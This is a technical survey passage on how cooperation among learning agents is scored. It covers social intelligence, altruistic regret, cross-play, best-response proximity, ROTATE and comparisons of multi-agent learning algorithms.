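### Socially intelligent agents

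In 2023, Loftin and colleagues proposed a criterion that again requires low regret against every partner. Under it, a class of agents is "socially intelligent" if every member is consistent and any two members are compatible. The main change from Powers and Shoham's criteria is that an agent can no longer use a merely safe strategy when its partner turns out to be a learner.

Such agents exist, and the construction is simple. The members of the class agree in advance on one undominated equilibrium for each game. An agent then does the following:

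1. It plays its part of the agreed equilibrium and keeps track of its external regret.
2. If the regret exceeds a threshold, it switches to multiplicative weights for the rest of the match.

The agent watches its regret because it often can't see directly whether its partner has left the equilibrium. If the equilibrium involves randomising, almost any short run of actions is possible. But when both players follow an equilibrium, neither has any regret on average, so a large regret suggests that the partner has left it.

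The threshold is εT − √((T/2) ln N) − 1, for N actions, T rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1. Here ε is the average regret the agent will accept. The square-root term allows for the regret that multiplicative weights may add after the switch, and the 1 allows for regret from the round in which the agent crosses the threshold.

For two actions, 1,000 rounds and a 5% chance of failure, the threshold is about 86. Chance alone would push either player past it in at most 5% of matches between members. After the switch, multiplicative weights adds at most 18.6, so expected regret never exceeds about 106. Allowing for unlucky random choices by the agent raises the total to about 144, or 0.144 per round. The published theorems omit the division by T in this last term, which would make the tolerance larger than any possible payoff. Multiplicative weights alone guarantees about 0.057 per round, so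 the agent accepts a weaker guarantee against non-members in return for compatibility with other members.

In the coordination game, with payoffs halved to fit the scale, members of the class would agree on (A,A). If one of them meets a stranger that always plays B, its regret grows by 0.5 per round, so it plays A for 172 rounds before it switches and learns to play B.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium the two agents can agree on is mutual defection. The next table shows which of these criteria each result meets when two agents of the same kind play that game.

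| Criterion | Both always defect | Both always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Powers and Shoham | Pass | Pass |
| Powers and colleagues | Fail | Pass |
| Bowling | Pass | Fail |
| Brafman and Tennenholtz, basic version | Pass | Pass, if each would punish defection |
| Brafman and Tennenholtz, highest total | Fail | Pass, if each would punish defection |
| Clifton and Riché, using the sum | Fail | Pass, if each would punish defection |
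| Loftin and colleagues | Pass | Fail |

Mutual cooperation fails both Bowling's criterion and social intelligence because both require low external regret. Powers and colleagues suggested that a form of regret that compares the agent with adaptive strategies might remove this conflict between low regret and cooperation. Liu and colleagues have since developed such a form, called repeated policy regret, and two tit-for-tat players meet its standard in long matches.

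### Altruistic regret

An outsider that meets a socially intelligent population does not know which equilibrium its members have agreed on. They may also use a secret opening, such as a fixed sequence of actions, and treat anyone who gets it wrong as a stranger. In 2024, Loftin and colleagues therefore studied an agent that first sees records of members playing each other. To score it, they defined altruistic regret:

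Altruistic regret = Σₜ (v* − vₜ)

Here vₜ is the partner's payoff in round t, and v* is its payoff in the undominated equilibrium that is worst for it. Apart from small errors, v* is the least that the partner could expect from another member of its population, so an outsider with no altruistic regret meets the same minimum standard as a member.

The formula does not include the agent's own payoff. Loftin and colleagues want an agent that cooperates with members of the population nearly as well as they cooperate with one another. They expect that, in practical tasks, results that are good for the partner will usually be good for the agent too.

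*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) applies the score to AI assistants. In its imagined example, Alice, a team leader, spends weeks teaching an assistant to give considerate feedback, but it is still terse under pressure and assigns work unfairly. Her colleagues stop telling it about their constraints, it doesn't ask, and she eventually abandons it. Counting only the partner's payoff makes sense here because the assistant is there to help its users.

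The score is harder to defend between players with interests of their own. The next table applies it to single rounds of three games.

| Game | Result | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Benchmark | Altruistic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| | Both cooperate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| | Only the partner defects | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
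| | Only the agent defects | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Coordination game | (B,B) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken | Both yield | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.33 | −0.51 |
| | Only the partner yields | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

In the coordination game, (B,B) correctly fails under this score. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection passes with a score of zero because it is the stage game's only equilibrium. In Chicken, an agent that always stands firm and takes the highest payoff in the table also passes, because the benchmark comes from the equilibrium that favours the agent.

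The best score in the table goes to an agent that lets itself be exploited. The score does not take into account what the agent loses by this. The effect of training therefore depends on how the designer uses the score. If the designer accepts any score up to zero, the agent may learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. If the designer always rewards a lower score, the agent will learn to cooperate unconditionally.

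Loftin and colleagues (2023) compare players with an equilibrium instead of the best joint result because they wanted a notion of cooperation that does not rule out consistency. Two consistent agents can't sustain mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Raising the benchmark to 0.6 would not help an outsider either. A consistent partner almost always defects, so the agent could give it 0.6 only by cooperating in half of the rounds, which would leave the agent with 0.1.

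### Why the partner has to be both consistent and compatible

If the agent knew its partner's payoffs, the partner's consistency alone would be enough. The agent could play its part of the benchmark equilibrium throughout, and a partner with low external regret would earn at least about v*. In the coordination game, the agent would play A until the partner followed.

These criteria are difficult to meet because payoffs are private. The agent doesn't know what a new partner wants, and learners that are merely consistent have no reason to reveal it. Records of past matches may not help, since a pair of consistent learners can settle into any coarse correlated equilibrium, including a bad one. Loftin and colleagues conclude that even with unlimited records, an agent could not always avoid altruistic regret.

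Compatible agents have a reason to reveal what they want, because they need to find a suitable equilibrium together. They could use the first k rounds as a handshake in which each player's actions encode its payoffs. But if they are not also consistent, nothing limits how they treat a partner that gets the handshake wrong. They may punish it forever. Loftin and Oliehoek's impossibility theorem implies that even a ban on permanent punishment would not guarantee that the partner could recover. Çelikok and colleagues add that in a match of fixed length, an agent that eventually forgives may do so too late.

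An outsider therefore has to learn the handshake almost perfectly. With N actions, the two players can produce N²ᵏ different histories in k rounds. If each history is equally likely and the agent has to guess whenever it meets one it hasn't seen, it needs records of nearly all of them. For two actions and a five-round handshake, the agent must have seen about 971 of the 1,024 histories to keep its chance of failure at 5%.

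The 2024 paper states that this lower bound grows with N²ᵏ, but its proof ends with N³ᵏ. N²ᵏ is correct, because the agent can't need more different histories than exist. The last step of the proof mistakenly divides by N − 1 instead of Nᵏ − 1.

A population with both properties can use the same kind of handshake, so an outsider still needs records to learn the opening. But it only has to imitate until it knows what its partner wants. After that, it can rely on the partner's consistency for the rest of the match.

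### Imitate, then commit

Loftin and colleagues turn this into a strategy with two stages. For the first S rounds, the agent copies what members of the population did in the same situation, and it picks at random in situations that the records don't cover. It then commits to one way of playing for the rest of the match:

1. It looks at the joint actions in the first S rounds and picks one of the partner's actions at random, in proportion to how often the partner played it.
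2. It works out how often it played each of its own actions in the rounds when the partner played that one.
3. It draws its actions from this mix in every remaining round.

Suppose the two players alternated between Bach and Stravinsky in the opening. The agent then commits forever to one of the two, each with equal probability. A consistent partner will learn to go along with either. The partner gets 1 per round if the agent commits to Bach and 2 if it commits to Stravinsky, so its expected payoff per round is 1.5, the same as when they alternated.

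The same reasoning works in general. If the partner answered each possible commitment with the action the agent picked in step 1, it would earn on average what it earned in the opening. Its best response earns at least as much, and a consistent partner comes close to its best response. The partner may find a reply that earns it more than the one in the opening, and the guarantee does not limit how much the agent loses as a result.

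The guarantee assumes that the partner is consistent over the whole match and that members are already compatible over the first S rounds. With payoffs between 0 and 1, K recorded matches and M possible sets of private payoffs, it is:

Expected altruistic regret per round ≤ 2δ + D + (2(T − S)/T + 1)ε

D = N²⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾ M S² ln K / K, or S if that is smaller

The superscript s is S, the length of the opening. D measures how far the agent's imitation may differ from what it imitates. The other terms allow for partners that fail to be consistent or compatible, and for the tolerance ε in both properties.

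The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the opening but not with the length of the match. If the agent imitated a member for all of a 1,000-round match with two actions, D would contain a factor of 2²⁰⁰², a number with more than 600 digits. With a five-round opening, the factor is 4,096, and about 36 million recorded matches would bring D down to 0.1 if there are two possible sets of payoffs.

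However, a five-round opening makes the rest of the bound weak. Suppose members lose one round to the handshake and then play perfectly. Over five rounds they may fall short of the equilibrium by 0.2 per round, so ε must be at least 0.2, and the last term alone is about 0.6 in a 1,000-round match. A 20-round opening lowers ε to 0.05, but keeping D at 0.1 then requires about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ records, and with δ = 0.05 the bound is still about 0.35.

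These figures describe the worst case, in which the agent learns nothing about one history from another. An agent that can generalise between similar histories should need far fewer records, but neither paper tests this experimentally. Çelikok and colleagues still suggest that copying people directly may not be the best training objective for assistants trained on human conversations. Users can change their behaviour when an assistant differs slightly from what they expect, and records of people talking to each other may not show how to respond to that change.

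## Scoring partners that share one reward

Many tests of cooperation avoid conflicts of interest by giving both agents the same reward. In Overcooked, a video game, two cooks share a small kitchen and together earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. In Hanabi, a card game, each player sees only the other's cards, and the players exchange hints to play the cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. Researchers use both games to study how well an agent works with a partner it has never met, a problem known as ad hoc teamwork or zero-shot coordination.

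With a shared reward, an agent's policy regret equals the welfare it failed to achieve with its partner. Let J be the return, the total reward the pair earns in a game, and let J* be the highest return any strategy could have achieved with the same partner. If the alternatives include every strategy, the agent's policy regret is J* − J. Both players receive J, so their average payoff is also J, and the best average payoff with this partner is J*. The agent's share of the welfare gap, in the split described earlier, is therefore J* − J. Adding the payoffs instead of averaging them doubles the gap but doesn't change how agents rank.

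External regret can still give a different result, because it doesn't count the loss when an agent in the coordination game stays on B with a partner that would have followed it to A.

For agents with the same partner, ranking by policy regret gives the same order as ranking by payoff. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROTATE* that this also holds for averages over many partners, if the partners and the chance of meeting each one are fixed. The choice of score matters when an evaluator divides the payoff by J* instead of subtracting it from J*, or looks at the worst partner instead of the average. It matters even more when the score is used to choose an agent's training partners.

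### Cross-play

Agents that share a reward can still fail to coordinate. In one game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses this game to criticise self-play, in which one learner controls both players during training. Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1. But agents from two separate training runs usually settle on different levers, so they average only 1/9 when paired.

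Their method, Other-Play, randomly relabels interchangeable options, such as the nine equal levers, for the agent's partner during training. Both players can then reliably find only the lever with a reward of 0.9. Two Other-Play agents have no policy regret, because 0.9 is the best return available with a partner that pulls that lever. They still score 0.1 below the game's best result, like two players stuck at a worse equilibrium.

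Cross-play detects the failure of self-play by averaging the returns of all pairs of agents from separate training runs. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds. All four methods build on the learning algorithm SAD.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
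| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Average policy regret is at least the difference between the two columns. A partner's self-play score is what it earns with one particular teammate, so the best response to that partner must score at least as high. SAD agents in cross-play therefore had an average regret of at least 21 points out of 25.

A method can also have a small difference between its self-play and cross-play scores because it does badly in both. One approach that Hu and colleagues abandoned, based on levels of reasoning about the partner, scored only 1.04 in self-play and 1.06 in cross-play at its lowest level.

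A high cross-play score doesn't guarantee success with people either. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and with a leading self-play agent. The people averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, even though the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

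Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* that cross-play within one algorithm is not a rigorous test on its own. Agents from the same algorithm share an architecture, so each may have implicit knowledge of how the other works.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested part of this worry in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026). They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for the cooperative game Yokai, varying the network type, learning-rate schedule, initial weights and other code details. They trained eight agents with each version, then discarded 11 versions whose agents did badly even in self-play.

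| Pairs of agents | Average return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same version, different seeds | 4.89 | 4.61–5.17 |
| Different versions | 4.85 | 4.75–4.94 |

Changing the implementation made no measurable difference, although the intervals include a loss of about 0.3. The test covers one game, one learning algorithm and one coordination method. The versions may also differ less from one another than programs that separate teams would write from the same description. Implementation did seem to matter in Hanabi, where Other-Play agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with one another, but scores dropped as the networks became more complicated.

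### Closeness to the best response

Most studies report an agent's average return over a set of test partners. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that this average does not account for the return possible with each partner, so a low return may come from a poor agent or a weak partner. They propose best-response proximity, which divides the agent's return with each partner by the return of that partner's best response (J/J*) before combining the results.

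Suppose that in Overcooked, a strong partner paired with its best response can deliver ten soups for 200 points, and a weak partner paired with its best response can deliver two for 40. Agent 1 averages 180 points with the strong partner and 10 with the weak one. Agent 2 averages 140 and 36.

| Score | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 95 | 88 | Agent 1 |
| Average policy regret | 25 | 32 | Agent 1 |
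| Average best-response proximity | 0.58 | 0.80 | Agent 2 |
| Lowest return | 10 | 36 | Agent 2 |
| Highest policy regret | 30 | 60 | Agent 1 |

Agent 1 is 7 points better on both average return and average regret. Proximity reverses the ranking because a soup is worth a tenth of the possible return with the strong partner but half of it with the weak one. Agent 1 is the better choice for delivering soup if the agent will meet both partners equally often. Proximity is more informative about how well an agent adapts to its partner.

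Like the normalised welfare gap, proximity depends on where the reward scale starts. Zero soups is a natural starting point in Overcooked, but a game with penalties may not have one.

An agent's overall score also depends on how its scores with different partners are combined. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. An agent that scores 0 with two of eight partners and 0.9 with the other six would get 0.9. This makes the result less sensitive to outliers, but an evaluator may most need to know about the partners with whom an agent fails completely.

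ZSC-Eval builds a varied set of test partners by training agents with extra rewards or penalties for particular events in the game. It then selects the partners whose best responses differ most, because partners that behave differently may still have the same best response. It also includes earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of five training methods with rankings from games with people. A correlation of 1 means that both rankings put the methods in the same order.

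| Test partners | Coordination Ring kitchen | Counter Circuit kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Programs that imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so the result for the first kitchen is weak evidence. The result for the second kitchen is stronger. Both results concern the choice of partners and are not direct evidence that proximity is a better score than average return.

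When Wang, Zhang and colleagues split the test partners by skill, the trained agents' proximity to the best response was lower with experts. Average return could have hidden this weakness. Expert partners make higher returns possible, so an agent can deliver more soup with an expert and still fall further short of the best possible return.

### Estimating the best response

Both regret and proximity require J*, which is rarely known exactly in games of this size. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for training and testing such agents, estimates it in three steps:

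1. Train a new agent with each test partner alone, for 10 million steps of play.
2. Pair every test partner with every agent from step 1.
3. For each partner, take the highest average return that any of these agents achieved.

The second step helps because an agent trained with one partner sometimes does better with another partner than the agent trained with that other partner does. Even so, agents trained with a varied population sometimes beat the estimates. *JaxAHT* attributes this to skills that carry over between partners, whereas an agent trained with only one difficult partner may never learn to work with it.

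An underestimate of J* makes every agent look better with that partner. If the true value is 100 and the estimate is 80, an agent that earns 72 gets a proximity of 0.90 instead of 0.72, and an estimated regret of 8 instead of 28. The underestimate is likely to be largest for partners that are hard to learn with, so agents may look best adapted to those partners.

A wrong estimate of a partner's best return can change the ranking by worst-case regret but not by average regret. Suppose the evaluator of the two Overcooked agents estimates the strong partner's best return at 160 instead of 200. Average regret falls by 20 for both agents, so Agent 1 stays 7 points ahead. But Agent 2's worst-case regret falls from 60 to 20, which is now lower than Agent 1's. Agent 1's stays at 30 because it comes from the weak partner.

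In this case the evaluator can notice the mistake because Agent 1 earned 180 with the strong partner. Raising the estimate to 180 puts Agent 2's highest regret at 40 and restores the original ranking. JaxAHT makes the same kind of correction, using the best return that any agent achieved. With this correction, an agent's score can fall when a better agent joins the test, even though its own play hasn't changed. If no agent beats the estimate, the evaluator won't notice that it is too low.

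### Training for the worst partner

The choice between return and regret also arises in training. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) treats training as a game against an opponent that sets how often the agent meets each partner. Under maximin return, the opponent favours the partners with whom the agent earns least, so Agent 2 above would practise more with the weak partner. Under minimax regret, it favours those with whom the agent falls furthest short of the best response, so Agent 2 would practise more with the strong one.

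Under maximin return, a single partner can prevent the agent from learning. If a partner permanently blocks the kitchen's only corridor, every agent earns nothing with it, and the opponent can choose that partner every time. Minimax regret avoids this problem because even the best response to the blocker earns zero, so every agent has zero regret with it. However, minimax regret requires an estimate of J* for every training partner. Villin and colleagues avoid the problem with maximin return by assuming that the agent's behaviour makes at least some difference with every partner.

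They first compared the two rules in a three-round prisoner's dilemma, where they could calculate everything exactly. The players don't share a reward in this game, so the scores use the agent's own payoff. In each round, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

| Training rule | Average return | Lowest return | Highest regret |
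|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| Every partner equally often | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |

Each rule did best on the score it was designed for. The agent trained for maximin return mostly defects, which guarantees it 3 points over three rounds. But when two players always defect, each earns 3 points instead of the 12 they would each earn by always cooperating, a loss of 9. Villin and colleagues note that because this agent trained against the worst partner, one that always defects, it had no experience with cooperative partners.

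The results were different in a cooking game like Overcooked, where both players share the reward for each delivery. The next table gives results for partners the agents had not trained with, including some from Melting Pot, a public set of tests.

| Test partners | Training rule | Average return | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners | Maximin return | 196 | 66 | 266 |
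| | Minimax regret | 172 | 65 | 248 |
| | Every partner equally often | 151 | 34 | 327 |
| Melting Pot | Maximin return | 274 | 225 | 118 |
| | Minimax regret | 207 | 149 | 187 |
| | Every partner equally often | 172 | 106 | 228 |

Maximin return did better in almost every comparison, and with the Melting Pot partners it even had the lower worst-case regret. Minimax regret did better only on worst-case regret with the new partners, by a margin well within the error of three training runs. Villin and colleagues suggest that their estimates of J* were too rough. If the estimate for a difficult partner is too low, the regret with that partner looks small, and the agent gets too little practice with it.

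They also prove that both kinds of training give some protection with unfamiliar partners, if each partner behaves much like one from training. If the difference in behaviour is at most ε, the lowest return drops by at most εT²r/2, where T is the number of rounds and r is the largest reward per round. This guarantee is weak in practice. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, ε was 0.5, so the bound allowed a drop of 11.25, which is more than the agent's guaranteed return of 3.

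### Partners trained to cause regret

Villin and colleagues choose from a fixed set of partners, while the ROTATE method creates new ones. ROTATE alternates between training a partner that exposes the agent's weaknesses and training the agent with all the partners created so far.

Wang, Rahman and colleagues show that the partner with the highest regret can also be the one with the lowest return. This can be a problem when regret is the target for the new partner, even though high regret means that a better agent could do much more. They test this in a five-round game with three actions: H, T and sabotage. H and T can lead to cooperation, but if either player chooses sabotage, the team loses 1 point and the game ends.

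Suppose that matching on H or T earns 1, a mismatch earns nothing, and the agent always plays H. A plain partner always plays T. A sabotaging partner also plays T, but sabotages the game as soon as the agent fails to match it.

| Partner | Return of its best response | Return with the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sabotaging | 5 | −1 | 6 |

The sabotaging partner causes the highest regret possible in this game by pushing the agent's return to the lowest possible value. The sabotage doesn't lower the best response's return, because the best response plays T from the start and never triggers it. But the agent can't learn to recover from a mistake with this partner, since nothing it does after the first round can help.

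Partners that learn this way may be rare outside training. Wang, Rahman and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that cooks well in a narrow kitchen but stops for the rest of the game if its partner comes too close. A designer might choose this behaviour for safety, but a partner trained to cause regret could learn it just because it ruins the game for an agent that doesn't know to keep its distance.

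Their first remedy is to reward the new partner for doing well with its best response as well as for causing regret. If λ is the weight of this reward, the partner's best-response return is at least

λ/(λ + 1) × (highest possible return) + 1/(λ + 1) × (lowest return with the agent)

In the example, λ = 1 guarantees a best-response return of at least 2, and λ = 3 guarantees at least 3.5. Either bound excludes partners that are useless to everyone, but not the sabotaging partner, because the best response to it earns 5.

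ROTATE therefore applies both parts of the score to every situation that arises in training, not only to the start of the game. After the agent's first mistake, a new teammate could still earn 4 with the plain partner but at most −1 with the sabotaging one. From that point on, the sabotaging partner causes no regret, and the low return possible with it reduces its score. With the payoffs above, the plain partner scores higher once the weight on returns in situations the agent reaches exceeds 0.8.

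In the sabotage game, partners trained only to maximise regret from the start chose sabotage almost every time in over a third of the 341 possible situations. ROTATE's partners almost never chose it in any situation.

Wang, Rahman and colleagues then compared ROTATE with six other methods on five Overcooked kitchens and a food-gathering game, using 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners per task. ROTATE had the highest average return, measured as a share of the best response's return, on five of the six tasks. On the other task, a kitchen in which each cook can work alone, the top method was one that trains partners to minimise the agent's return. That method came last on the two tasks where the players most need each other.

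Putting more weight on the best response's return makes training partners more cooperative. In the food-gathering game, higher weights improved both training scores and results with new partners. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, training scores rose steadily with the weight, but results with new partners were best at intermediate weights.

ROTATE uses regret to create partners, but the agent then practises with all the stored partners equally often, rather than more often with those that produce the most regret. Some regret is unavoidable, as with the grim-trigger partners in the left-right game, and an agent that kept practising with such partners could stop improving.

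### Why regret helped in one study and hurt in another

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about regret. It compares several rules for choosing which of 6,000 generated Overcooked kitchens an agent practises in. Two existing methods, Robust PLR and MAESTRO, favour kitchens with high estimated regret. MAESTRO also chooses the partner, from a collection of earlier versions of the agent. In cross-play, agents trained with either method did worse than agents trained on randomly chosen kitchens.

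The method by You and colleagues resembles MAESTRO but favours kitchens and partners with low returns. It beat the other methods in all five test kitchens when the partner was a program that imitates people, and in all but the hardest kitchen with 20 human participants. Robust PLR also improved in all five kitchens when You and colleagues replaced its regret score with return, so the method's advantage is hard to attribute to some other feature.

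They conclude that regret is unsuitable for cooperation because it measures missed opportunities without considering coordination. This explanation doesn't fit games with a shared reward, where the missed opportunity is exactly the reward the team lost. A more likely explanation is how the two methods estimated regret.

| | Robust PLR and MAESTRO, as tested by You and colleagues | ROTATE |
|---|---|---|
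| What the score influences | Choice of kitchens and, in MAESTRO, earlier versions of the agent | Training of new partners for a given task |
| Estimate of regret | How far rewards exceed the agent's own forecasts | Return of a trained best response minus the agent's return |
| Test | Five new kitchens | New partners on six familiar tasks |
| Result | Worse than random choice in cross-play | Best on five of six tasks |

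Robust PLR and MAESTRO estimate regret from how far an agent's rewards exceed its forecasts, without training a best response. If an agent earns nothing in a difficult kitchen and expects to earn nothing, its estimated regret is close to zero, even though its true regret may be large. The agent would then practise less in the kitchens where it has most to learn. Consistent with this, MAESTRO's stored kitchens became easier during training, while those chosen by low return became harder.

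The cooking experiment by Villin and colleagues also supports this explanation. They did train best responses, though imperfect ones, and on all their measures minimax regret beat practising equally with every partner. No study has compared the two ways of estimating regret with all else equal, so the explanation remains an inference.

Choosing partners by low return worked well in the experiments by You and colleagues and by Villin and colleagues, but failed on the tasks in the ROTATE study that most required teamwork. This may be because the first two methods only select partners that already know how to play. Training a partner to lower the return rewards it for becoming useless. You and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, which is that choosing by low return can produce combinations of kitchen and partner that are too difficult to learn from.

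ROTATE's advantage also looks smaller in JaxAHT's later comparison, which gave competing methods equal training and tried up to 140 settings for each method on each task. ROTATE was among the three strongest methods, but none of them won on every task. One of the other two, Fictitious Co-Play, doesn't use regret. It trains ordinary self-play agents from different random seeds and keeps earlier versions of them as less skilled partners.

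## How rankings of agents change with the criterion

ROTATE's lead shrank from one study to the next, although both measured returns with unfamiliar partners. Rankings can change when studies differ in training, partners, games or match length, even if the criterion stays the same. To isolate the effect of the criterion, an evaluator has to score the same matches by more than one criterion.

### Five learners, five criteria

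Before language models, most such comparisons involved learning algorithms for small payoff tables. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, tested five:

- JAL estimates how often the partner plays each action and picks the best response.
- CJAL makes the same estimate separately for each of its own actions.
- WoLF-PHC, which Crandall also used in 2014, learns faster when it is losing.
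- RegMat (regret matching) is a consistent learner.
- NashQ learns both players' payoffs and plays a Nash equilibrium whatever the partner does.

Every pair of algorithms played 78 two-player games for 100,000 rounds each. The players had the same favourite outcome in 21 of them and different favourites in the other 57. The algorithms also played 500 random three-player games. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy scored the last fifth of each match. The table averages the results over the three sets of games. The payoff column gives each algorithm's own payoff as a share of the maximum, and the other columns give the share of matches that ended at or near each kind of result.

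| Algorithm | Own payoff | Nash equilibrium | Pareto-optimal | Highest sum | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAL | 82.5% | 90.0% | 82.7% | 72.0% | 66.8% |
| CJAL | 82.6% | 86.9% | 84.6% | 73.1% | 67.8% |
| WoLF-PHC | 82.1% | 91.0% | 80.1% | 70.2% | 65.5% |
| RegMat | 81.7% | 91.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 65.0% |
| NashQ | 82.6% | 88.6% | 83.5% | 71.4% | 66.4% |

The ranking by equilibrium is almost the reverse of the ranking by welfare. CJAL came first on the three welfare criteria but last on equilibrium. RegMat came first on equilibrium but last on the sum and the product. The paper's text also ranks RegMat last on Pareto-optimality, but WoLF-PHC is slightly lower in the paper's figures. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy concluded that there was no clear winner.

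The differences are only a few percentage points. Whenever the players' favourite outcomes differed, CJAL's lead on the sum and the product was statistically significant, but the other four algorithms were statistically tied. The data therefore support ranking CJAL above the other four by welfare, but not ranking those four against each other.

CJAL may stand out because it estimates its partner's behaviour separately for each of its own actions. Suppose that two players of the prisoner's dilemma have both cooperated in half of the rounds and both defected in the rest. JAL estimates that its partner cooperates half the time, so it expects 0.3 from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting, and it defects. CJAL estimates that its partner cooperates when it cooperates and defects when it defects, so it expects 0.6 from cooperating and 0.2 from defecting, and it cooperates. JAL treats the partner's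 behaviour as fixed, as external regret does, whereas CJAL treats it as depending on CJAL's own behaviour, as policy regret does.

Two features of the scoring also affect the results. Payoffs in these games are ranks, such as 1 to 4, so adding them assumes that one step up the ranking is worth the same to every player. The result rates use each player's average strategy, as if the players chose independently. Two players who alternate between Bach and Stravinsky have the highest possible product of average payoffs, 4.5. The method would instead use the product for two players who each choose at random, about 1.1, and would therefore fail the pair for taking turns.

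### When the criterion stays the same

*Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* shows how much a ranking can change under a single criterion. The paper compares the average payoffs of 11 algorithms that played one another in 600 games of 13 kinds. Q-learning, which does not account for its partner also learning, had the highest average, at 0.714 on a scale from 0 to 1. The runner-up averaged 0.710, a statistical tie, and an algorithm that acted at random averaged 0.480.

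Q-learning was among the best algorithms in 10 of the 13 kinds of game. In the other three, fictitious play and a bully algorithm called "determined" were among the best instead. Determined always plays its part of the equilibrium that gives it the highest payoff. It was the best reply to the runner-up, but it tended to do worse against a copy of itself than against other algorithms, because two such agents can keep playing their parts of different equilibria.

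Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, ran a broader comparison of 25 algorithms in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. They ranked the algorithms on six metrics, all based on the algorithm's own payoffs:

- average payoff over all games and partners
- the share of partners against which the algorithm earned more than any other
- its lowest relative score
- its share of a simulated population in which successful algorithms spread
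- its results in two kinds of elimination tournament

The next table shows the ranks of seven algorithms on two of the six metrics, with one rank for each of the three game lengths, in order. It also shows each algorithm's average rank over all six metrics and three lengths.

| Algorithm | Rank by average payoff | Rank by worst case | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
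| Bully | 3, 2, 1 | 7, 13, 20 | 4.8 |
| Fictitious play | 2, 8, 14 | 2, 8, 16 | 8.1 |
| Q-learning | 17, 17, 7 | 17, 18, 7 | 14.4 |
| Exp3 | 19, 23, 11 | 16, 23, 6 | 17.2 |
| CJAL | 24, 14, 14 | 24, 12, 15 | 17.3 |
| GIGA-WoLF | 14, 19, 23 | 14, 15, 21 | 18.1 |

In games of 50,000 rounds, Bully ranked first by average payoff but twentieth by worst-case payoff. Both ranks come from the same matches, so the difference is due to the criterion. Bully presumably earns a lot from partners that yield and little from those that don't. For fictitious play, the length of the game mattered more than the criterion. Its rank by average payoff fell from second to fourteenth as the games got longer, and its worst-case rank fell at almost the same pace.

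S++, which adds the filter from Crandall's 2014 paper to the algorithm S, was first or second on every metric at every length. Algorithms that minimise regret, including Exp3 and GIGA-WoLF, did poorly overall. None of the six metrics measures regret or the partner's payoff, so the study doesn't show how these algorithms would rank by either.

CJAL did much worse here than in the study by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy. The partners, the games or the details of the program must explain at least part of the difference. The change from welfare to the algorithm's own payoff cannot explain all of it, because CJAL was also level with the best on its own payoff in the earlier study.

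### People as partners

Crandall and colleagues also paired S++ with people in four games of at least 50 rounds. S++ cooperated well with copies of itself, but it and its human partners both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently, so the low rate does not show that S++ was a worse partner than a person.

The researchers then built S#, which can use messages to announce its plans and respond to its partner's proposals. Without messages, S# is identical to S++. They tested S# in three studies with 220 people and 472 repeated games. In the last study, allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both when two people played each other and when a person played S#.

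A follow-up paper, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, reports that without messages, S# cooperates substantially more with similar machines than with people. An evaluator who tested S# only with copies of itself would therefore overestimate how well it cooperates with people, even if the criterion stayed the same.

### Melting Pot and the average of the tested agents

Melting Pot, which Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests a group of newly trained agents in a simulated world with "background" agents they have never met. The score is the average payoff of the tested agents. It excludes the background agents' payoffs, so it can rise while total welfare falls.

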